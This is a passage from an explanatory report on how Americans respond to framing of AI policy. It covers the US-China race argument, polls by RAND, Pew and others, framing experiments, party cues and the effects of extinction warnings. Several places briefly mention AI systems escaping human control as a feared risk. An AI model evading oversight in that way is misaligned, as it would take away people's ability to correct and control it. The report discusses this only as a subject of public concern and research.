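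A lead could even help with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make its systems safe. Trump made a looser version of this point in September, suggesting that winning would help with the risks. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if the leader wants to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that China might not passively let America pull ahead.

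The two critiques partly conflict. Abiri says that leads disappear within months and so have little value. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might improve itself so quickly that one country gains a decisive advantage. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously, as defenders of the race believe, but people would also have very little time to notice a system escaping their control. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how fast AI will speed up its own development, a question that is unlikely to be covered in a senator's press release or a short news report.

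Someone can accept the first two premises without opposing rules. Export controls on chips are rules on American companies, and according to Abiri, one round of them cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. The Trump administration tightened such controls in November 2026 to protect the American lead. It evidently objects to only some rules, and the race frame alone does not explain how to choose between them.

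### What the polls asked

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the earliest experiment on how Americans respond to this frame. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. In the first, a senior National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third warned of the same risk but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

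Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05. It would have been strongly negative if people had seen the policies as opposites.

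Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinion. Zhang and Dafoe estimate that it lowered agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's version described the same danger but had no such effect. With three articles and two statements, there were also six chances for one result to stand out by luck. Every group in the experiment was told about an arms race, so it cannot show how the race frame itself affects opinion. The introduction already contained much of the security official's argument, which may be why he did not clearly change opinion.

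In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants more caution in AI development, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches to AI. One was a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The other was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

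This question made people choose, but its wording favored the careful option, which promised protection from terrorists, while the fast option didn't warn about what might happen if China got there first. Another question in the same poll was more balanced, and the result was closer. Half the respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage, through safety restrictions and testing, to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Even the more popular option assumed that America had a lead and should use it.

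RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to show that Americans do accept the frame. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a "must-win" contest and answered with "a resounding yes."

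That answer doesn't follow from the numbers. Respondents could choose a 10 without giving anything up or ranking AI against health care or any other priority. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications gave American leadership a higher rating but were not more worried about China. RAND took this to mean that many of them wanted the technology's benefits, which is different from wanting to beat a rival.

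Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to RAND's 72, though the 43 percent figure alone makes support sound much weaker. A newspaper could accurately report from this survey either that most Americans think leadership matters or that fewer than half think it matters a great deal.

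| Survey | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | Each policy came with a cost, but people could support both | Weak agreement with both |
| AI Policy Institute, first question | Had to choose between a careful approach and top speed | 75% of each party chose care |
| AI Policy Institute, second question | Had to choose between restricting powerful AI everywhere and outpacing China | 50% to 23% for restrictions |
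| RAND | Importance of American leadership, with no cost mentioned | 72% rated it 6 or higher out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of American leadership, with no cost mentioned | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |

These results are compatible. Suppose the same 100 people had answered both Pew's question and the institute's first one. If 77 thought leadership at least somewhat important and 75 preferred a careful approach, at least 52 must have held both views. The real surveys questioned different people two years apart, so 52 percent is only an illustration, but it shows that both majorities can exist without any voter being confused. Someone can want her country to lead and still want it to test its AI systems first. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five 2026 polls in which majorities were uneasy about AI's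 pace, and the same attitude would explain their unease.

Most Americans seem to accept that leadership in AI matters and that Chinese leadership would be worrying, but they do not seem to accept that these concerns rule out limits on AI. The reason is less clear. Some may think that safety rules would barely slow development, while others may expect a real delay and be willing to accept it. None of these surveys included a question that separates these views. A better question would be whether the law should require safety tests even if they delayed new American models by six months and China might catch up in that time. Zhang and Dafoe's statement about cooperation comes closest because it mentioned giving up American advantages, and respondents still weakly agreed with it. But it concerned cooperation in an arms race, not regulation at home.

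Few Americans share Trump's belief that the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said that China was more advanced, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Even among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 30 percent put China ahead and 17 percent put the United States ahead. An appeal to protect the American lead may therefore mean little to many voters, although an appeal to catch up might work better.

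More Republicans than Democrats called leading extremely or very important, by 54 percent to 34 percent. In 2024, the parties had not differed when the institute asked people to choose between care and speed. Trump's speeches about winning may have influenced his supporters since then, but the two questions were too different to tell. Age divided people even more than party did. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 thought leading was that important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over.

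### Rivals who make agreements

The race frame became harder to use in the autumn of 2026, when Trump and Xi began to make agreements about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, their governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." If reporters adopt the new term, readers will find it even harder to tell ordinary competition over AI from the race to superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues fear.

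The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and headlines about the meeting gave nearly opposite impressions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented a disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented an agreement. Both had some basis, since Trump could oppose global regulation and still accept a few limits. But someone who saw only the first headline would have had a very different idea of whether the rivals could cooperate than someone who saw only the second.

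Bessent gave the most specific news the next day, when he said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. This matters for the danger of war because Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would encourage governments to automate such decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

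Reuters still mentioned the race in its report on the deal, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Its first sentence said the leaders had agreed "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy." Bessent argued that the agreement was unrelated to the competition and would survive it. He may be right, but a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to let its machines decide faster. The report quoted no one outside the Trump administration on whether the promise could hold.

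## How much can an article or a politician's cue change opinion on AI?

Reuters' report on the military agreement gave readers both a message, that rival governments could agree on a limit to AI, and a messenger, a member of Trump's cabinet. News about policy usually combines the two, so a poll can't show which changed a reader's mind. An experiment can, if it varies one and keeps the other the same. Researchers have varied the message far more often than the politician.

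### Two articles about AI

*Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports one of the fullest American tests of a news article's effect. The survey, conducted in May 2024, included 3,165 members of an online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then went straight to the questions, while two other groups first read a mock news article of a little over 400 words.

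The benefit article said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each student. The risk article covered the same topics but described harms. For example, it said students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

Everyone then rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The risk article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.40. The scale spans six points, so these changes were about 13 percent and 7 percent of its range.

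Opinions on policy changed much less. When Palm and colleagues asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's development, the risk article raised the average answer by 0.21 points, or 3.5 percent of the scale's range, and the benefit article did not lower it. People could apparently become more hopeful about AI and still want the government to regulate it.

An average change of 0.21 doesn't show how many people changed their minds. It could mean that 21 readers in every 100 moved up one step, or that seven moved up three steps.

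The articles could also shift answers to the belief questions more easily because both covered the same five topics. A reader who has just read that AI may ruin education may simply repeat this when a pollster asks about education. The question about regulation required readers to draw a further conclusion from what they had read. It was also so general that a senator who wants Congress to preempt state laws and one who wants to license AI developers could both call federal regulation extremely important.

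### Who stayed in the experiment

The main weakness of the design is how Palm and colleagues dealt with people who didn't read. They ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so its hurried members stayed in unless they failed a separate attention check. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the benefit article and 877 for the risk article. If the groups started out equal in size, the two article groups lost more than a third of their members.

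This matters if patient readers already thought differently about AI. For example, if the patient members of the control group rated AI's effects 0.2 points lower than the control group as a whole, then compared with them, the risk article would have lowered ratings by 0.60 points and the benefit article would have raised them by 0.60. Bad news would no longer appear twice as powerful as good news. If patient readers were instead more hopeful than average, bad news would be even more powerful than it looked.

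The small effect on regulation is even less certain. If patient readers already rated regulation 0.21 points higher in importance, the risk article had no effect on that rating, and the benefit article may have reduced support. The most reliable figure is the 1.20-point gap in beliefs between the two article groups, a fifth of the range, because both groups went through the same filter.

Palm and colleagues asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and separately whether people supported its further development. The paper's text reports the same effects for both questions, 0.24 for the benefit article and -0.67 for the risk article, with the same levels of statistical significance. This could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely, so the figures for both questions are worth checking against the regression tables in the supplementary appendix before quoting them.

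Palm and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. Each article combined several frames, so we can't tell whether the passage on surveillance had a larger effect than the one on jobs. And no participant read both articles. People who follow the news will usually see both praise and criticism of AI in the same week, and framing theory predicts that competing frames will weaken each other's effects.

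### One sentence, with or without a robot

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two competing frames, "social progress" and "Pandora's box", on 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Each frame was one sentence long. One group read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and another read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither.

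Palm and colleagues report that support for developing AI was 59 percent with the hopeful sentence, 55 percent with the frightening one and 58 percent with neither. Bingaman and colleagues themselves reported averages on an index from 0 to 4, which combined support for developing AI, funding research on it and not banning it. The hopeful group averaged 2.59, the frightened group 2.41 and the control group 2.50. Neither group's average differed clearly from the control group's, but the two differed from each other by 4.5 percent of the scale's range.

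People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, which was not clearly different from the average for either sentence alone. Because each sentence had so little effect on its own, this result doesn't show that competing messages cancel out.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures of the Siri logo and an Amazon speaker, some a pair of friendly robots, and others the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with Siri and the speaker, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening sentence came with the film villains.

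That gap is 12 percent of the range, slightly smaller than the effect of Palm's risk article on beliefs. It is probably an overestimate, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, some of which will be extreme by chance. Even so, an editor may add to the framing of a story on chatbot rules by illustrating it with a Terminator.

Length may well help explain why 400 words persuaded people and one sentence didn't, but the experiments also used different questions and panels, and ChatGPT came out between them. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read a sentence or a full article would better test the effect of length.

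### When the messenger is a scientist or a reporter

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave some Americans a positive or negative paragraph about AI and the environment, and gave others no paragraph. They analyzed answers from 2,142 people. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. The negative one said that using AI for every Google search would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland. Half the people given each paragraph read that the information came from a scientific study or a scientist, and half read that it came from a news article.

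The control group expected AI to be slightly good for the environment, with an average of 8.5 on a scale from -100 to 100. The positive paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. As in Palm's experiment, support for regulation changed much less.

| Message | Change in views of AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues, risk article | -13% of the range | +3.5% |
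| Palm and colleagues, benefit article | +7% | No reduction |
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative paragraph | -15% | +2.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, positive paragraph | +10% | -2.1%, not clearly different from zero |

Even the 2.7 percent is only borderline statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance that they would test for a change in one direction only, and the result would have fallen just short of the usual standard under the more common two-sided test.

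These small numbers could mean that people hold firmer opinions about policy than about technology. But another of Brodeur's questions suggests that the effect depends on how closely the policy relates to what people read. The positive paragraph, which was about energy use in buildings, raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, almost 8 percent of the range. Stricter rules for AI companies had a weaker connection to that topic. A news story may therefore change opinion more on the bill it describes than on regulation in general. Neither experiment tested a story about a bill, which is what readers of Washington coverage usually get.

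The negative paragraph also affected opinions on a subject it hadn't mentioned, lowering expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive paragraph had no clear effect on those expectations. Palm's risk article made people more cautious about releasing new AI applications and less trusting of science, while the benefit article did neither. It is plausible that bad news about AI affects a wider range of opinions than good news, but these experiments are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Brodeur's negative paragraph was about AI in general while the positive one was mostly about buildings, and Palm's groups had the problem with hurried readers.

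Attributing the information to a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, only the appeal of an AI-enabled refrigerator depended on the source. This result is narrow because the two versions differed by a few words and neither source was tied to a political party. A conservative reader has little reason to reject an unnamed study about air conditioning but might well reject the same paragraph if it came from Senator Chris Murphy.

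### A politician without a party

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to testing a political cue. It included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The 3,979 Americans took part between October 10 and November 4, 2024, just before the presidential election.

Some people read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI that the researchers had written for a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. The control group read no statement.

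Among the Americans, the pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.3 percentage points, the optimistic one lowered it by 5.7, and the balanced one had no clear effect. Battiston and colleagues also asked whether people would sign a petition on Change.org, and offered one to match each statement. The optimistic and balanced statements each made Americans about five points less willing to sign any petition, while the pessimistic statement had no clear effect.

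The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential," goes further than these results. Only two of the three statements reduced willingness to sign. The control group read nothing, so the reduction could have come from what the politician said rather than from the fact that a politician said it. People who have just read that AI will create jobs and that a leader has a plan for it may see less need for a petition, whoever the source is. To show that politics itself discouraged people from signing, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same words attributed to a teacher or an engineer.

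Signing a petition is a more demanding test than ticking a box, but the result is based mostly on what people said they would do. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample actually signed, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read.

Battiston and colleagues' experiment handled inattentive readers better than Palm's. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, though they could go back and reread it. Some gave up, especially younger, poorer and less educated people, which left the groups unbalanced. When the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for this, the effects became slightly stronger.

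They also surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, which none of the other three teams did. By then, those who had read a statement no longer differed from the control group in their demand for government action. The smaller sample could have missed a modest effect, and a presidential election had taken place in between. Still, this is the best evidence on how long the effect of one message lasts, and it suggests that a single article will not change opinion for long. Reading similar articles every week could have a more lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

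The statements mostly influenced people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for action among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised fears of job losses mainly among optimists. Opinions therefore moved closer together. Zaller's theory would predict the reverse for a real party leader, whose well-informed opponents would reject the message. The fictitious politician had no party, so readers had no partisan reason to reject what he said.

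In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both what a message said and who delivered it, so that they could separate the two effects. Their representative survey of Americans used messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models, and measured support for policies regulating AI. The abstract gives no results, and none seem to have been published since.

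### How state legislators began to divide

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on how AI becomes a party issue comes from legislators. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado from 2019 to 2022.

The two parties agreed about the problem in general terms. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about particular remedies and uses. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Half the Democrats thought the risks of police use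 of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

The debate in Idaho illustrates how much the definition of the problem mattered. In 2019, a Republican legislator sponsored a bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Other legislators disputed that it was biased. The sponsor and his allies then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. They dropped the requirement for proof, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

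Transparency was a more popular frame, but the change of wording doesn't fully explain the bill's success, because the bill itself had become weaker. It also had well-organized support from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds and helped draft the bill. The software threatened those companies' business by making it easier to release people without bail.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurers and civil rights groups on opposite sides. The next year, a law restricting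 facial recognition in policing and schools won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance law.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: the definition of the problem, the choice of remedy, the groups involved, and the established policy area to which legislators attach the issue. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for the search for a policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. For example, a bill about police software has a better chance if its sponsor can present it as a bill about how governments use technology.

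This also makes messages harder to distinguish from cues, because a frame can act as a party cue when it reminds people of an older fight. Colorado Republicans did not need a party leader to tell them which side to take on insurance algorithms once the debate was about racial discrimination and the burden on business. Reporters may supply such cues without quoting any politician, for example by describing an AI bill as a civil rights measure.

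Only about 2 percent of those invited took the survey, so it is weak evidence for claims about all state legislators. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that partisanship killed. Still, the findings fit a larger pattern. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed city and county officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Democrats were more supportive of regulation, but Republicans were moving toward majority support for it.

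### Are party cues overtaking the message?

Since those studies, Trump has made faster AI development a central policy. If party cues now mattered most, Republicans should have grown friendlier to AI and more opposed to regulating it, and Democrats should have done the opposite. Attitudes toward AI do seem to be shifting this way, at least when people judge the industry, but attitudes toward regulation mostly aren't.

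In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2026). By May 2026, Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats much less so. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring Republicans.

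This makes an earlier sign of agreement look less solid. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* reports that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. But Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. If the two parties were moving in opposite directions, their levels of concern had to be equal at some point, and a poll taken then would look like consensus.

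There is much less sign of a partisan split on regulation. In a spring 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The parties hardly differed, although the gap between them was 65 to 76 percentage points on most other issues. The overall figure was the same in the summer, according to the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).

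Republican voters have heard Trump's case against regulation, and many do not accept it. In a Politico (2026) story on a poll of Republicans, Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said most of them were "not buying this idea" that having no rules at all would work best. Republican voters also hear a different message from other Republicans, such as Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, who opposed Trump's attempt to preempt state laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights." Polls that ask only about regulation can't show whether these voters are ignoring party cues or following the ones they prefer.

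There may also be no gap because the question was worded in general terms. State legislators in both parties wanted to start regulating AI but then disagreed about how. Voters may also disagree when they have to choose a remedy. They already differ by party on who they think will gain or lose from AI, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a summary of a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians.

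Data centers are the clearest case of a cue and a message pushing opinion in different directions. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that opinions of these projects shifted when a Politico poll associated them with Trump. This is direct evidence that his name affects opinion, but the trend since then shows that other things do too.

| Opposed to a data center within three miles of home | January 2026 | July 2026 |
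|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 33% | 53% |
| Trump voters | 26% | 33% |

These figures come from Politico's polling, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Both groups moved against data centers, although the gap between them grew from 7 points to 20, which looks like polarization. Trump voters moved against them while their president was promoting them. If only his cues mattered, these voters should have become more supportive. Something else must have influenced both groups, perhaps electricity bills, news of local protests or plans for a site nearby. Party loyalty may have affected how quickly each group responded.

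Politicians have not divided neatly along party lines either. In June 2026, Grist noted that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Trump ally, was urging strict rules for data centers, while New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, would not say whether she would sign a one-year moratorium. As long as this continues, voters will get mixed cues, and what they read and see can influence their opinions more.

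Polls taken months apart can't settle how much of the change in opinion comes from articles and how much from politicians' cues. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to read an article that argues for or against one AI safety bill. Each version would also, at random, mention Trump's support for the bill, mention a leading Democrat's support, or mention no politician. Researchers could then compare whether the politician's name or the article's argument changed opinion more, at least for that bill.

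## What do urgent warnings and calls to act do to readers?

An article that supports an AI safety bill will usually include a warning, which may describe how bad a danger is, how soon it will arrive, and what someone should do about it. A writer can change any one of these without changing the others, though critics often lump them together as alarmism. For example, a forecast can describe a terrible danger that is still distant or a mild one due next spring, with or without a remedy. Urgent language presents a danger or opportunity as close and delay as harmful. Prescriptive language tells readers or officials what must or should happen.

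The best-known warning about AI contains no urgent language. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives. The signers wanted the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Despite the severity of the danger, the sentence gives no date, and the action it proposes is so vague that a senator who wants to license AI developers and an executive who opposes every current bill could both sign it.

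News reports often combine these parts differently. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) opens with a harm and a date but no remedy. A hurried reader might take 2030 as the date of the layoffs, but it is the date by which experts expected significant advances in AI. In an October article for Axios, Maria Curi was much more prescriptive and advised AI executives to talk less.

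| Text | How bad | How soon | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | No date | A "global priority," with no measure named |
| Opening of the Semafor report, April 2026 | "Significant job losses" | AI advances "by 2030" | Nothing |
| Curi's Axios article, October 2026 | A policy debate becomes a "moral panic" | Already happening | Executives should "do less" |

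How severe an outcome would be is also a separate question from how likely it is. Two people can agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome while one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a million. The 2023 statement includes no estimate of that chance, which probably made it easier to sign.

### Why a warning may need a remedy

The theory of fear appeals comes mainly from research on health campaigns. In communication scholar Kim Witte's 1992 version, a reader first judges whether the danger is serious and could affect her. If she decides that it is minor or couldn't affect her, she stops paying attention. If the danger frightens her, she then judges whether anything would work against it and whether she could do it. She tries to reduce the danger if she believes she can, but otherwise she can still reduce her fear by putting the article down or deciding that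 the writer exaggerates.

Radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in basements and cause lung cancer, is an easy case. A leaflet can describe the cancer and explain where to buy a test kit, which gives homeowners something to do. Without that explanation, they may throw the leaflet away.

Warnings about AI rarely give ordinary readers a simple step they can take themselves. To see a point in acting, a reader has to believe that Congress could pass a useful law, that companies would obey it, and that her vote or letter would make the law more likely. A congressional aide who reads the same article can start drafting an amendment. Washington outlets write for people like the aide, so their calls to act may suit those readers but leave everyone else feeling helpless.

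Urgent language could either engage readers or discourage them. A near danger is more threatening, so it should get their attention. But a deadline two years away leaves less time for a remedy, and readers familiar with Congress's record on technology may conclude that it will miss the deadline.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have complained more that the warnings distract from present harms than that they make readers avoid the subject. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week later, a Washington Post article called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought believers were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe. Politico's sources made a similar complaint that year about the fellows in congressional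 offices.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make readers less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

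Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how significant they would be.

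The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines, as a share of each scale's range. "Unclear" means the result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so a few were likely to look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +7% | Not reported | +6% |
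| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +4.5% | Not reported | +3%, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not measured | +4%, unclear | +1%, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not measured | -5%, unclear | +1%, unclear |

Reading about AI catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it. In Study 1, it also made them more worried about immediate harms, rather than distracting them from those harms. The effects were small. When Study 3 used a ten-point scale for capability instead of a five-point one, concern about existential harm rose by only about 3 percent of the range, and the effect was no longer clear.

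One result in Study 2 favored the critics. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a rise of 0.11 points, give or take about 0.3, which would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42 among Americans. The Study 2 result is probably a fluke, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

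Participants in Study 3 thought AI was much less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd because existential harm includes the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take the existential scenarios literally, or perhaps both ratings were already near the top of the scale.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed supply of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for biased hiring software. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A Senate hearing lasts a few hours, so the time senators spend on runaway AI leaves less for fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as humanlike, makes this distinction between readers and institutions and leaves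 open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The experiments also compared existential headlines with no headlines, whereas an editor has to choose one story over another. In practice, stories may not have competed much for space, since extinction warnings took up little of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues sorted. Hoes's own conclusion was more cautious than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she concluded that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

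Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, attracts investment and gives technology executives a bigger role in policy, and so draws attention from harms their products already cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in this argument. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, in which case the warnings didn't cause the investment. More investment also needn't reduce attention to present harms, because companies worry that those harms will damage their brands. However, the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms. Researchers might be able to test that possibility with records of hearings, lobbying and enforcement, but not with survey experiments on readers.

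### A frightening article and a hopeful one

An Oxford master's student came closer to testing the effect of offering a remedy by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it escaped control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

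The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Nine percent of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk "extremely high," the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

The articles ranked differently on support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three raised support, the hopeful one most, though the differences among them could easily have been chance. The fearful article most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risks or start a conversation about them.

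Readers of the fearful article became more supportive of regulation even though the article offered no remedy for the threat. This fits poorly with fear-appeal theory's prediction that people tend to dismiss a threat when they are given no remedy. The survey itself may have contributed, because it asked about a new federal agency, a remedy the article hadn't mentioned. Newspaper readers aren't asked such a question. The student also found that people considered the fearful article less credible, so some of them may have been protecting themselves by discounting it.

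The hopeful article's advantage on regulation seems to have come more from readers' belief that regulation would work than from their feeling hopeful. Readers who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. But the student did not randomly assign feelings or beliefs, and people who already trusted government may have been more likely both to say regulation would work and to support it. The articles also differed in content as well as emotion, because the hopeful one included information about solutions, so the experiment does not show that a cheerful tone makes people want regulation. An article that explains what a testing agency would do might have the same effect in a flat tone.

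### Does it help to say "soon," or "must"?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of urgency by giving people different dates for the same AI forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes the experiment, which included 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many kinds of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast was for 2026 in one group, 2030 in another and 2060 in the third. A control group received no timeline.

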